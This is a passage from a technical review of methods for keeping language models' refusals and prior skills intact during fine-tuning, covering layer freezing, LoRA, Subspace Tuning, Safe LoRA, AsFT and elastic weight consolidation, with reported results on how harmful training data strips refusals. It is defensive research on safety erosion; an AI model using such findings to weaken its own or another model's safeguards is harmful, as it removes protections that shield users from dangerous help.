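| OLMo 2 13B | 21 of 40 | 99–100% | 0–1% | 89–95% | 23–63% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 32 of 48 | 97–99% | 0% | 92–98% | 65–84% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 40 of 48 | 91–93% | 0–1% | 87–96% | 70–86% |

Freezing the published safety layers did no better. Lee and colleagues tried it in the four models for which the original paper gives a range of layers, and refusal rates ended between 0% and 19%. Freezing the same number of layers elsewhere worked about as well. This suggests that the published layers offer no special protection when the training data strongly discourage refusal. It doesn't contradict the original result, which involved no direct training on harmful answers.

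The classifier columns look better than the refusal columns because Lee and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal only if it matched one of a fixed set of phrases. In the models with frozen layers, 30% of answers contained no such phrase but were still safe according to Llama Guard, up from 7% without freezing. Most of these answers included a legal or ethical warning. When asked for a program to steal company data, one model just repeated the request and added that it was "highly illegal and unethical". An answer like that doesn't help anyone commit a crime, so the benefit is real. Freezing the same number of layers at the other end of the network produced almost none of this benefit. Even so, roughly half or more of the answers were still unsafe in five of the six models.

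### Where a behaviour is computed and where it can be protected

Lee and colleagues' search had pointed to the right place. When they trained Llama with nothing frozen, copying in the old model's state at layer 15 restored most refusals, even though training had also changed all the layers above. So the damage that mattered was at or below layer 15. When they froze layers 0 to 17 and trained again, copying had almost no effect until layer 27 or 28. The new training had stopped the refusals in a different way, by changing layers that had done little harm the first time.

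Patching can show that a model whose weights have changed in a given way still refuses if one layer's state is correct, but it can't show what another round of training would change if that layer were frozen. Gradient descent lowers the loss using whatever weights it can change, and a large network can usually produce the same answer in several ways. As Lee and colleagues froze more of Llama, the total size of the weight changes fell to as little as 0.55 times the original, but the average change in each unfrozen matrix grew to as much as 1.57 times the original. They also cite a similar finding that the layer that appears to hold a fact is often not the best one to edit.

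Freezing nearly all the weights does not reliably preserve the behaviour either. With only the last layer trainable, the two OLMo models still refused 66% to 96% of harmful requests, but the other four refused at most 13%. Methods that restrict the direction of an update rather than which weights it can change, and adapters that leave the whole base model frozen, may also still allow changes that weaken the behaviour.

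The most relevant result for a well-meaning fine-tuner comes from Lee and colleagues, who trained Llama 3.1 8B on 100 examples for a legitimate task. Of these, 5% were harmful, as might happen if a company's records included a few bad answers. The model still refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests when its first 18 layers were frozen. It refused at most 10% with nothing frozen and at most 6% with the top 18 layers frozen, so the location of the frozen layers clearly mattered here. The model with its first 18 layers frozen also learned the task. Its loss on unseen answers fell from 1.94 before training to between 1.52 and 1.56, compared with 1.44 to 1.53 without freezing. It refused none of the harmless requests in an over-refusal test.

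Freezing protected the model only within a narrow range. When 15% of the examples were harmful, refusals fell to between 8% and 14%. Even the 5% figure represents only five examples out of 100. When Lee and colleagues trained on harmful examples alone, freezing worked with five or ten examples but failed with twenty-five. The limit may therefore depend on the number of harmful examples rather than their share. At 5%, a company with 10,000 records would have 500 harmful ones, and this experiment provides no evidence that freezing would work with that many.

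## Do low-rank adapters and restricted update directions forget less?

A low-rank adapter (LoRA) leaves all the original weights frozen and trains a small addition to some of the weight matrices. If W₀ is a frozen matrix, the adapted model uses

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

where B has r columns, A has r rows, and α is a constant that scales the addition. The number r is the adapter's rank, commonly between 8 and 64. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix contains about 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, B and A contain 32,768 values each, so the fine-tuner trains 65,536 values, or 0.4% as many. This saves a lot of memory, which is the main reason people use adapters.

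B starts at zero, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the old one. W₀ stays frozen during training, but the model's answers come from W₀ plus the adapter, and that sum changes from the first training step. The rank limits how many independent directions the change can have, but it doesn't limit the change's size or prevent it from altering whatever produces refusals. The only guarantee is that the fine-tuner can recover the old model by removing the adapter.

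### What adapters forget

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) compared adapters with full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights. They trained the base version of Llama 2 7B on code or mathematics, using adapter ranks of 16, 64 and 256, and tuned the learning rate separately for each method. To measure forgetting, they averaged the scores on three tests of common sense and school science.

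The results differed between coding and mathematics. After training on coding questions and answers, the fully fine-tuned model scored 0.414 on the old tests, compared with 0.509 for the rank-64 adapter. The lower-rank adapters also learned less about coding, but the rank-256 adapter matched full fine-tuning on the coding test and still forgot less. In mathematics, the rank-256 adapter forgot almost as much as full fine-tuning (they scored 0.567 and 0.559 on the old tests after 16 passes), and full fine-tuning offered the better trade-off between learning and forgetting. When the team trained on billions of tokens of mathematical web pages instead, full fine-tuning scored 0.293 on a school maths test and the best adapter scored 0.203, with nearly identical scores on the old tests.

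An adapter that learns less is likely to forget less, so Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the methods at equal accuracy on the new task. They trained RoBERTa, a small older language model, on six classification tasks. LoRA still forgot less than full fine-tuning, except at high learning rates, where it forgot more and accuracy on the new task did not reveal this.

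Their explanation uses the singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into a sum of simple parts:

W = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Each part takes the component of the input along the direction vᵢ, multiplies it by σᵢ, and outputs the result along the direction uᵢ. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. By convention the largest σ comes first, so the first directions have the strongest effect on a typical input.

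Shuttleworth and colleagues found that full fine-tuning left the leading directions of the weight matrix almost unchanged, while LoRA often added new ones unlike any in the original matrix. They call these intruder dimensions. When they varied the learning rate, models with more intruder dimensions almost always forgot more (a rank correlation of 0.97).

They then shrank the intruders after training to test whether intruders cause the forgetting. In a Llama 2 model trained on mathematics with a rank-256 adapter, they reduced the largest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its size. This removed a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy on the new task by only 0.1%. Shrinking ordinary directions of similar size made forgetting worse, which is good evidence that intruders are a cause. The repair needs no data, only the weights from before and after fine-tuning.

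Intruder dimensions also accumulate over repeated fine-tuning. When the team trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each adapter into the model before starting the next, the adapted models lost performance on earlier tasks faster than the fully fine-tuned model, and those with the lowest ranks did worst. A model that a company updates every few months with a new adapter might therefore forget more than one it updates by training all the weights.

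### What happens to refusals

Neither study measured refusals. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* includes a direct comparison on two small chat models with rank-64 adapters. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated the chat models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful).

| New data | Qwen3 1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3 1.7B, full | Llama 3.2 3B, LoRA | Llama 3.2 3B, full |
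|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before fine-tuning) | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 school maths problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| 100 Alpaca examples chosen to do damage | 3.15 | 3.68 | 1.18 | 3.70 |
| 100 pieces of risky financial advice | 3.94 | 3.78 | 4.71 | 3.82 |

The adapters protected Llama well on the harmless datasets but barely protected Qwen. On the risky financial advice, they made both models worse than full fine-tuning did. The paper states that every kind of fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but two of the Llama adapters scored 1.10, just below the original model's score.

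The Llama results may overstate how well LoRA preserves safety. The paper doesn't report how well the models learned their tasks, and it used the same learning rate for both methods, although Biderman and colleagues found that each method needs its own. Some of the LoRA-trained Llama models may have stayed safe because training had barely changed them.

The amount of training also seems to matter. Guo and colleagues' adapters gave few harmful answers after training on 100 Alpaca examples but many after 5,000. Vishnubhotla and colleagues, who chose their adapters by accuracy on the new task, mostly found small changes. An adapter can be fairly safe when the task is easy and the training is short, but low rank alone does not ensure this.

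### Subspace Tuning

A more deliberate approach is to choose which directions an update may take. *Towards Continual Learning* (Chavan, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) presents Subspace Tuning, which trains the weights directly, without an adapter, but blocks changes to the leading singular directions of each weight matrix. The idea is that these directions carry most of what the model already knows, and that those with small singular values leave enough room to learn a new task.

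Consider a matrix with only two singular directions, σ₁ = 10 and σ₂ = 0.1, where the fine-tuner wants to protect the larger one. Any update to this matrix consists of four numbers:

- a changes how much of the first input direction goes to the first output direction.
- b sends some of the second input direction to the first output direction.
- c sends some of the first input direction to the second output direction.
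- d changes how much of the second input direction goes to the second output direction.

Subspace Tuning sets a, b and c to zero and keeps d. If it protected only the output side, it would remove a and b but leave c, and an input along the first direction would then produce something new. The method therefore has to project on both sides. For a full-sized matrix, the permitted part of an update ΔW is

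Π(ΔW) = (I − UₖUₖᵀ) ΔW (I − VₖVₖᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix, and Uₖ and Vₖ contain the k leading output and input directions. The bracket on the left removes everything that would appear along a protected output direction, and the bracket on the right removes every response to a protected input direction. The k protected parts of the matrix then stay exactly as they were.

Chavan and colleagues usually protect 99% of the directions. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, that leaves 41 input and 41 output directions free, or 41 × 41 = 1,681 adjustable numbers. A rank-8 adapter for the same matrix has 65,536. The method leaves more adjustable numbers in rectangular matrices, and it doesn't restrict the token embeddings or the normalisation layers.

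Subspace Tuning needs only the old weights to find the protected directions, so it belongs to the first of the four levels of "data-free". But it needs about as much memory as full fine-tuning, which rules it out for many people who use LoRA.

#### Why the projection must come last

Projecting the gradient onto the permitted directions is not enough to keep the weight update within them, because most fine-tuners use an optimizer such as Adam, which rescales the gradient separately for each weight. Suppose the only permitted direction moves the first weight three times as far as the second, and the projected gradient is (3, 1). On its first step, Adam divides each number by its own size, which gives (1, 1), a different direction.

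Chavan and colleagues measured this effect by teaching a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, eight simple facts and phrases. All versions learned them almost perfectly. The last column gives the rise in loss on four ordinary sentences outside the training data.

| What the method projects | Share of the weight change in protected directions | Rise in loss on other text |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98% | 13.0 |
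| The gradient | 69% | 0.72 |
| The gradient, then the total weight change | 0% | 3.28 |
| The optimizer's step | 0% | 0.13 |

Subspace Tuning uses the last version. Adam sees the full gradient and proposes a step, and the method then removes the forbidden part.

The version in the third row never changed the protected directions, yet it did more damage than the version that put 69% of its change there. This complicates the theory that forgetting depends on which directions an update changes. Chavan and colleagues attribute the damage to badly scaled steps. Adam divides by a running estimate of the gradient's size, and projecting the gradient makes that estimate too small, so the steps become too large. The size of a change in the free directions evidently matters as well.

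#### Refreshing the protected directions

The weight matrices change during training, so their leading directions can rotate away from the ones the method protects. Chavan and colleagues offer an optional refresh that recomputes the decomposition from the current weights every 10 or 100 steps. This opens up new directions for updates and helps the model learn. It also weakens protection of the original model, because each refresh protects the current weights, including any damage already done to them.

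#### Results

The most striking result comes from training Qwen3-8B on FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports. Prior capability was measured as the average score on five tests covering science, general knowledge, mathematics, coding and instruction following. It fell from 81.0 to 23.7 after ordinary SFT but was 82.3 after Subspace Tuning. Accuracy on FinQA rose from 70.5 to 72.3 with SFT and to 73.0 with Subspace Tuning, so protecting prior capability did not reduce performance on the new task.

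The closest earlier method is OPLoRA, which Xiong and Xie (2025), in *OPLoRA*, built by placing the same two projections around an adapter:

ΔW = (I − UₖUₖᵀ) BA (I − VₖVₖᵀ)

OPLoRA proves that this preserves the k leading parts of the matrix exactly. But it protected only 16 or 128 directions out of thousands, and the proof doesn't limit how large the update can grow in the others. A large enough update there would become a new leading direction, so OPLoRA does not rule out the intruder dimensions that Shuttleworth and colleagues linked to forgetting.

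Chavan and colleagues also compared their method with Sculpting, which projects the gradient and removes only the part called a in the example above. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over science, finance, pathology and medicine.

| Method | Accuracy on the new task | Prior capability |
|---|---|---|
| (before fine-tuning) | 71.0 | 81.0 |
| Ordinary SFT | 75.8 | 37.6 |
| Sculpting | 77.9 | 54.9 |
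| OPLoRA, original settings | 74.7 | 63.1 |
| OPLoRA, protecting 99% | 74.8 | 73.1 |
| Subspace Tuning, no refresh | 75.7 | 79.6 |
| Subspace Tuning, refresh every 10 steps | 79.5 | 74.9 |

Protecting more directions accounts for much of the gap between OPLoRA and Subspace Tuning. The rest may come from the optimizer, because Adam updates the adapter's two factors and receives no gradient along protected directions.

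The averages don't show that, without a refresh, accuracy fell on two of the four new subjects, from 78.3 to 77.3 in pathology and from 74.8 to 72.4 in medicine. Refreshing every 10 steps raised accuracy above its starting level in both, but prior capability then fell by 8.7 points for pathology and 9.8 for medicine. A hospital training a model on either subject would have to choose between keeping the old skills almost intact and learning the new material.

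The collapse under ordinary SFT also looks worse than a careful fine-tuner would see. Chavan and colleagues used one learning rate for all methods and did not tune it for each. When they varied it on FinQA, SFT reached its highest task accuracy at the lowest rate they tried. They also saw much smaller losses with an older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

- **Tool use:** SFT lost 11.3 points of prior capability and Subspace Tuning lost 5.6.
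- **Medicine:** SFT lost 7.1 points and Subspace Tuning lost 4.7.
- **Science:** SFT lost 5.5 points and Subspace Tuning lost 5.7, even after the team protected fewer directions so that the model could learn the task.

The method seems to work better in larger models. After five passes over the science data, Qwen3 1.7B lost 8.0 points of prior capability, while the 8B and 14B models lost only 0.9 each. The method also did well when Chavan and colleagues trained one model on several subjects in turn, a setting where LoRA struggled in the RoBERTa experiment. With a refresh every 10 steps, training on science after FinQA did not reduce accuracy on FinQA.

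#### Was it tested on safety?

Chavan and colleagues found that Subspace Tuning left models two to four times closer to the original in KL divergence, but they measured this on Wikipedia text. They did not send any of the models harmful requests or test for over-refusal. A model could match the original closely on Wikipedia text and still have lost many of its refusals.

One of the tests for Qwen2.5, TruthfulQA, bears on honesty because a model must choose true answers over common misconceptions. Training on tool use with SFT lowered the model's score from 47.6 to 39.5, while Subspace Tuning kept it at 47.6. After training on medicine, the score was 36.5 with SFT and 41.4 with Subspace Tuning. After training on science, the two methods scored almost the same.

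The other result comes from training Olmo 3 on its own rewritten answers to medical questions. The model sometimes referred to a "reference solution" that nobody had given it, and adding Subspace Tuning made this much less common. These results are encouraging, but they provide little evidence about whether the model would still refuse to help with a poisoning.

### Directions taken from the alignment itself

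The largest singular directions need not be the ones that matter for safety. A fine-tuner who has both the aligned chat model and the base model it came from can subtract one from the other and use the difference to choose directions. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, compute this difference for each layer:

V = W_aligned − W_unaligned

The method trains an adapter in the normal way, then compares each layer's update with its projection onto V. Where the two are dissimilar, it replaces the update with the projection. It needed to do this in about 11% of the layers in Llama 2 and up to 35% in Llama 3. It requires no examples and no further training.

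The standard formula for the projection is V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ. If V is square and has full rank, this equals the identity matrix and leaves the update unchanged. Hsu and colleagues prefer a faster approximation, VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. This multiplies the update along each of V's singular directions by σ²/‖V‖, where σ is the singular value for that direction. If all the singular values are below 1, as they may well be when two models differ only slightly, the update shrinks in every direction. Some of the benefit may therefore come from simply weakening the adapter in the chosen layers.

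Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, apply a similar idea during training. They split each update into a part along the difference between the two models and a part perpendicular to it, then add a penalty on the perpendicular part:

L = L_task + λ‖ΔW_perpendicular‖²

They compared the two methods with plain rank-8 adapters by training Llama 2 7B Chat to sort news articles by topic. The table gives the harmful-response rate.

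| Harmful examples in the new data | Plain LoRA | Safe LoRA | AsFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 17.6% | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| 20% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 6.0% |

Both methods help a great deal when the data contain harmful examples. With clean data, this experiment leaves little room for improvement, and the difference of 0.8 points is too small to mean much. Sorting news is also unlikely to weaken refusals much, so a better test would use harmless data known to weaken them.

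It is also unclear whether AsFT works because of the direction it uses. Yang and colleagues point out that harmful updates are nearly perpendicular to the difference between the two models, with a cosine similarity of about 0.0006. But so are random updates, at about 0.0085, because in a space with billions of dimensions almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to any given one. If the difference is treated as a single direction, as it is in these measurements, the penalty applies to almost the whole update and closely resembles a penalty on any change to the weights.

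Yang and colleagues showed that penalising movement along the difference had no benefit, which is to be expected if the penalty covered only one direction out of billions. A penalty of the same strength on all movement would have been a more informative comparison.

#### Who has both sets of weights?

Developers of many open-weight models, including Llama and Qwen, publish both the base and the chat version for download. Some developers release only the finished model, and people fine-tuning through a hosted service usually get neither version.

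For that case, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the chat model on harmful data and treated the resulting change as the direction to avoid. On training sets that were 10% harmful, this lowered the average rate from 14.8% to 9.0%, compared with 3.2% for the version that uses the base model. Using harmful data this way also requires the fine-tuner to obtain harmful examples and produce an unsafe model.

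Even when both sets of weights are available, V reflects more than safety, because post-training also teaches a model to hold a conversation, follow instructions and format its answers.

### The curvature objection

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* argues that avoiding sensitive directions at the start of training is not enough. The argument begins by assuming that the aligned model already behaves ideally on a set of alignment prompts, though a weaker assumption also works. For a small weight change Δθ, the loss of good behaviour is then approximately

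½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

where F, the Fisher information matrix, measures the model's sensitivity on those prompts. The argument then requires three conditions:

1. A small number of directions account for nearly all of the sensitivity.
2. The gradient of the new task initially has almost no component in those directions.
3. As training proceeds, the gradient turns towards them.

A simple example shows how the third condition can follow from the shape of the training loss. Let x be a harmless direction and y a sensitive one, and suppose the new task's loss is

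L(x, y) = −x + cxy

At the starting point, x = y = 0, the gradient has no y component, so training moves only along x. After time t, x is about t, and the slope in the y direction is now c times t. Training therefore begins to push y as well, and y reaches about −ct²/2. If the behavioural loss is ½λy², where λ is the sensitivity, then it is

½λ(ct²/2)² = λc²t⁴/8

Under the paper's fourth-power law, doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16, so a model could look safe for a while and then deteriorate quickly. This would fit the sudden failures that some researchers have reported.

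The general proof is weaker than the example. It shows that the damage is at least some multiple of t⁴ minus an error that may be as large as a multiple of t³. For small t, t³ is larger than t⁴, so the error can outweigh the t⁴ term and leave no useful lower bound. The example avoids this problem only because its behavioural loss is exactly quadratic.

The experiments don't test the law either. They confirm that sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions, and that full fine-tuning on the more damaging datasets mostly moved the weights further along those directions. The same measure didn't clearly work for adapters. The researchers couldn't measure how strongly the gradient turns because the calculation takes too much computation, so we don't know how often real fine-tuning meets the third condition. The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence doesn't show that the damage is inevitable.

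### Does projecting every step answer the objection?

In the simple example, removing the y component from every step keeps y at zero, however large the loss gradient along y is. The paper's theorem describes training without projection, so it doesn't apply directly to Subspace Tuning. Safe LoRA projects only once, after training, but this also removes whatever has accumulated in the forbidden directions. Its weakness is that the rest of the adapter was trained to work with the part that projection removes.

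The paper anticipates this reply and warns that the sensitive directions may rotate as the weights change, which would make a fixed projection outdated. The Subspace Tuning results give some reason to doubt that this is a serious problem for general skills. The version with fixed directions retained the most prior capability, while refreshing them every 10 steps lowered the average from 79.6 to 74.9. However, refreshing also gives training more freedom to change the model, so this is not a clean test.

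A larger uncertainty is whether Subspace Tuning protects the right directions. It selects them by the size of their singular values, but the curvature argument is about the directions to which refusals are most sensitive, and nobody has shown that the two sets are the same. The pruning experiment by Wei and colleagues showed that refusals can depend on a small part of a model, which might lie in the 1% of directions that Subspace Tuning leaves free.

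Before training, a fine-tuner could check how much of the sensitivity lies in the free directions by estimating the Fisher information from public harmful prompts and the old model's own refusals. Some adapter methods already use Fisher information to choose their directions. If much of the sensitivity lies in the free directions, the fine-tuner could protect those as well, but that would mean moving from level one to level three.

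## Can elastic weight consolidation work without the old data?

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalizes changes to the weights rather than forbidding some of them, as freezing and projection do. The penalty is larger for weights that have more influence on the model's outputs. EWC measures this influence with Fisher information, which has to be averaged over a set of inputs, so someone fine-tuning without the original data has to find other inputs or do without the measurement.

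### Where the penalty comes from

Suppose fine-tuning changes the weights by d. One way to measure the change in behaviour is the KL divergence from the old model to the new one, averaged over some set of inputs x:

D(d) = average over x of Σ_y P_old(y | x) × ln(P_old(y | x) / P_new(y | x))

When d is zero the two models are identical, so D is zero. D can never be negative, so this is also its lowest point, and its slope there is zero. For a small change, the quadratic term is therefore the first one that matters:

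D(d) ≈ ½ dᵀ F d

F is the second derivative of D at the old weights. Only the term −ln P_new depends on d, and because probabilities always sum to one, its average second derivative equals an average of products of first derivatives:

F = average of g gᵀ, where g = ∇ ln P(y | x)

The average runs over the inputs x and over answers y sampled from the old model. This is the Fisher information matrix. For a model with 8 billion weights it has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store, so EWC keeps only the diagonal, which has one entry per weight. Adding that to the loss on the new data gives

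L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ,old)²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced EWC in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits in a series of tasks, each with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. The network forgot earlier tasks under ordinary training, but EWC let it learn new ones without forgetting. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication with the same title, also found much less forgetting with EWC, but slightly worse learning. Both groups still had the old data when they computed F.

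Aich (2021), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC)*, derives the same penalty from Bayes' rule. The old data define a probability distribution over the weights, which EWC approximates with a bell curve centred on the old weights and narrowest where F is largest. This derivation assumes that the original training reached a minimum of its loss. A fine-tuner without the old data cannot check that assumption, but the KL derivation doesn't need it.

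Both approximations introduce error. Suppose the output depends only on the sum of two weights, so that all four entries of F are 1. Raising one weight by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves the output unchanged, but the diagonal penalty is 1. Raising both by 1 produces a divergence of 2, but the diagonal penalty is still 1.

The quadratic approximation can also badly underestimate a large change. Suppose a single weight equals the log-odds of refusing, ln(p/(1 − p)), in the model that refused a request 98% of the time before fine-tuning and 60% afterwards. The Fisher information for that weight is p(1 − p), or 0.0196 before fine-tuning. The weight falls from 3.89 to 0.41, for which the approximation gives a divergence of 0.12 nats, while the true divergence is 0.42 nats.

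In this example, F is also smallest when the model is most certain. It is 0.25 for a request the model refuses half the time and 0.001 for one it refuses 99.9% of the time. EWC may therefore do little to protect the most reliable refusals, even when the original data is available.

### What the wrong inputs do

van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, separates the two averages in F. The inner one is over the old model's own answers, which a fine-tuner can obtain from the reference model. The outer one is over inputs from the old data, which the fine-tuner doesn't have. If the substitute inputs include no harmful requests, a weight that matters only for refusing them will have a Fisher value near zero, and EWC will let training change it freely.

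A model with two weights shows how much this can matter. Both weights start at 0, and the new task pulls both towards 1:

L_new = ½(w₁ − 1)² + ½(w₂ − 1)²

The old behaviour depends only on w₁, with true Fisher values of 9 and 0, so the old loss rises by ½ × 9w₁². With λ = 1, training stops moving w₁ when

(w₁ − 1) + 9w₁ = 0

which gives w₁ = 0.1. The other weight has no penalty and goes all the way to 1.

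| Fisher values in the penalty | w₁ | w₂ | Rise in old loss | Remaining new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 4.5 | 0 |
| True values (9 and 0) | 0.1 | 1 | 0.045 | 0.405 |
| Wrong values (0 and 9) | 1 | 0.1 | 4.5 | 0.405 |
| Equal values (9 and 9) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.81 |

If the proxy data reverse the two values, the old loss rises a hundred times as much as it does with the true values. The old behaviour degrades as much as it would with no penalty, and the model still learns less of the new task. An equal penalty protects the old behaviour as well as the true values do, but doubles the shortfall on the new task. A fine-tuner who doubts the proxy data may reasonably prefer the equal penalty.

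### The same penalty on every weight

Penalising changes to all the old weights equally is a form of L2 regularisation. It uses only the old weights, so it is at level one of the four levels of "data-free".

*Recall and Learn* (2020) reaches it by way of EWC. The paper treats the quadratic penalty as a simulation of the pretraining loss. Since computing F would take the pretraining data, it replaces every Fisher value with a single constant γ. Its optimizer, RecAdam, then combines the two losses as

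L = s(t) L_new + (1 − s(t)) (γ/2) Σᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ,old)²

where s(t) rises from near 0 to near 1 during training. The model first stays close to its old weights and gradually shifts to the new task.

*AdaptSum* (2021) applied RecAdam to BART, a summarisation model, partly because pretraining data are usually unavailable. But RecAdam's schedule is a poor fit for preserving values, because the penalty for moving away from the old weights has almost vanished by the end of training, and a long run could still erase the old behaviour. A fine-tuner who wants to keep that behaviour should leave the penalty on throughout.

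### Fisher information from public data

In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2025), Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues tested whether public data can replace the original data. Their method, LaLoRA, applies the EWC penalty only to the weights in a low-rank adapter. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.2 3B to solve school maths problems with a rank-16 adapter, and measured forgetting by the average score on three tests of common sense and school science. They used training data for the same three tests as the proxy data for F.

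The results cover each penalty at two strengths, a strong one chosen to favour the old tests and a mild one chosen to favour the new task. All scores are percentages, averaged over three training runs.

| Method | Old tests | School maths |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 60.9 | 24.8 |
| L2, strong | 65.7 | 18.4 |
| L2, mild | 63.3 | 24.8 |
| LaLoRA, strong | 64.9 | 24.0 |
| LaLoRA, mild | 63.5 | 25.3 |

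With strong penalties, the results are similar to those in the two-weight example. L2 preserved slightly more of the old skills but lost 6.4 points on the new task, while LaLoRA lost 0.8. With mild penalties, the two methods' results were too close to tell which was better. MIGU, which uses no Fisher information and updates only the parameters with the largest outputs, scored 63.8 on the old tests and 25.3 on school maths, about the same as mild LaLoRA.

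Sliwa and colleagues also computed F from each proxy dataset separately. A set of pronoun puzzles or a set of science questions was enough on its own to reduce forgetting on all three tests, though using all three datasets together worked best. So the proxy data need not match the old skill exactly. However, all of the datasets test similar reasoning, so these results are little evidence of whether a proxy without harmful requests would protect refusals. The experiment could not have tested refusals, because a base model has had little training in refusing.

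The method needed very little data. One batch per dataset worked almost as well as two, and three gave no further improvement. More elaborate versions of F, which keep some of the interactions between weights, did not work better than the diagonal version.

LaLoRA's estimate has a weakness because an adapter's B matrix starts at zero. Small changes to A therefore don't affect the outputs, so every Fisher value for A is zero and the penalty applies only to B. The estimates for B then become outdated as A changes during training.

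Sliwa and colleagues suggest that developers publish a precomputed F with their models, after a privacy review. This would solve the problem of missing inputs without releasing the data. To protect values, the developer would have to include the safety and character data in the estimate, and preferably publish a separate F for each.

### Fisher information from the model's own text

A fine-tuner could also generate the inputs with the reference model. F would then measure how much each weight matters for the model's typical output. Requests for help with a poisoning are probably rare in such text, so F could still be low for the weights behind refusals.

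Adding public harmful prompts, with the reference model's own answers, would address this at level three. But F is averaged over all the inputs, so if 1% of them are harmful, they count for only 1% of the average. Sliwa and colleagues estimate F separately for each proxy dataset and add the results, which would keep a small set of harmful prompts from being diluted. F can be very small for confident refusals, so a fine-tuner might also need to scale up the estimate from that set. The same approach could cover honesty or character if the fine-tuner has prompts that bring them out.

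The answers should also be sampled from the reference model, because the Fisher information's link to KL divergence holds only for such answers. Many implementations instead use the dataset's answers, which gives the empirical Fisher. If someone else wrote those answers, the model may assign them low probability, and the gradients will then partly reflect how much the model would have to change to imitate that writer.

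### How the calculation changes the result

van de Ven compared five ways to compute F, all with the original inputs. A network learned to classify ten kinds of picture in five stages, two kinds at a time. Its average accuracy at the end was 69.5% without EWC. With EWC it was:

- 84.9% when F was exact, with every possible answer weighted by its probability.
- 84.6% when F was exact but used only 500 inputs per stage.
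- 83.8% with one answer sampled from the model for each input.
- 83.3% with the correct answer for each input.
- 83.4% when the code averaged the gradients in a batch before squaring them.

The last version is probably the most common, because popular software libraries use it. It can badly misestimate F for an individual weight. If two examples have gradients of 3 and −3, the average squared gradient is 9, but this version gives 0 because it averages the gradients before squaring. Van de Ven recommends saving time by using fewer inputs and computing F exactly for each.

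A language model has too many possible answers for an exact calculation, so the practical choice is to sample answers and square the gradient for each one separately. Judging by these results, this lowers accuracy by about a point, which is small compared with the 14 points EWC gained over no protection. The experiment doesn't show what happens when the inputs are wrong.

How F is calculated has a larger effect on the best penalty strength, λ, which differed by orders of magnitude between versions. *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same in an image model, where the best λ was 100,000 with an exact F and 10 million with an empirical one. A fine-tuner who copies λ from a paper but computes F differently could end up with almost no protection or almost no learning. It is safer to try a wide range of values and test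 each resulting model on both the new task and the old behaviour.

### Recovering it from the original training

The developer has usually computed something close to F already. Most developers train with Adam, whose running estimate of each gradient's size is an average of its squares:

vₜ = β vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) ḡₜ²

where ḡₜ is the average gradient over the batch at step t. Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025), in *Fishers for Free?*, used the final values of v in place of F. In EWC experiments on a set of 100 kinds of picture, this gave an accuracy of 75.3%, compared with 76.0% for F computed in the usual way. They had to multiply v by the number of examples behind the usual F, and accuracy fell to 61.5% without this correction. Computing F took about 20 minutes, while loading the saved values took less than a second.

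This would give a fine-tuner information from the original training without its data, but Li, Dangel and colleagues note that developers don't commonly share the optimizer's state. Even a published state might not help much with refusals. At the usual β of 0.999, v mostly reflects the last few thousand steps. Olmo 3's training ended with reinforcement learning on data that had no safety category, so its final state would mainly contain information about mathematics, coding and chat. Those gradients also depend on the rewards, so v approximates the Fisher information less closely.

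Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Alignment Training for Large Language Models*, avoided gradients altogether because they considered F too expensive for a large model. They assumed that a group of weights matters more if earlier training moved it further. If Cᵢ is the mean squared change in group i, its importance is

Fᵢ = F_max × exp(Cᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Cⱼ)

Someone with both the base and the chat version of a model could compute this without examples. But fine-tuning usually moves weights very little. If the weights in a group moved by about 0.001, C is 0.000001 and exp(C) is 1.000001. Taken literally, the formula gives every group almost the same importance, so the penalty is effectively L2 again.

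With Llama 2 7B, the full method raised the win rate against reference summaries, as judged by GPT-4, from 63.8% with standard training to 72.5%. But the method also alternated between two kinds of training, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of F.

### AlignGuard-LoRA

AlignGuard-LoRA, by Das, Borah and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization*, was designed specifically to protect refusals. It works on an adapter's update, BA:

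1. Compute the Fisher matrix for each layer from the gradients of the new task's loss, typically on 256 held-out examples.
2. Find the directions with the highest sensitivity, keeping enough of them to cover 80% of the total.
3. Split the adapter's update into the part along those directions, which the paper calls alignment-critical, and the remainder.
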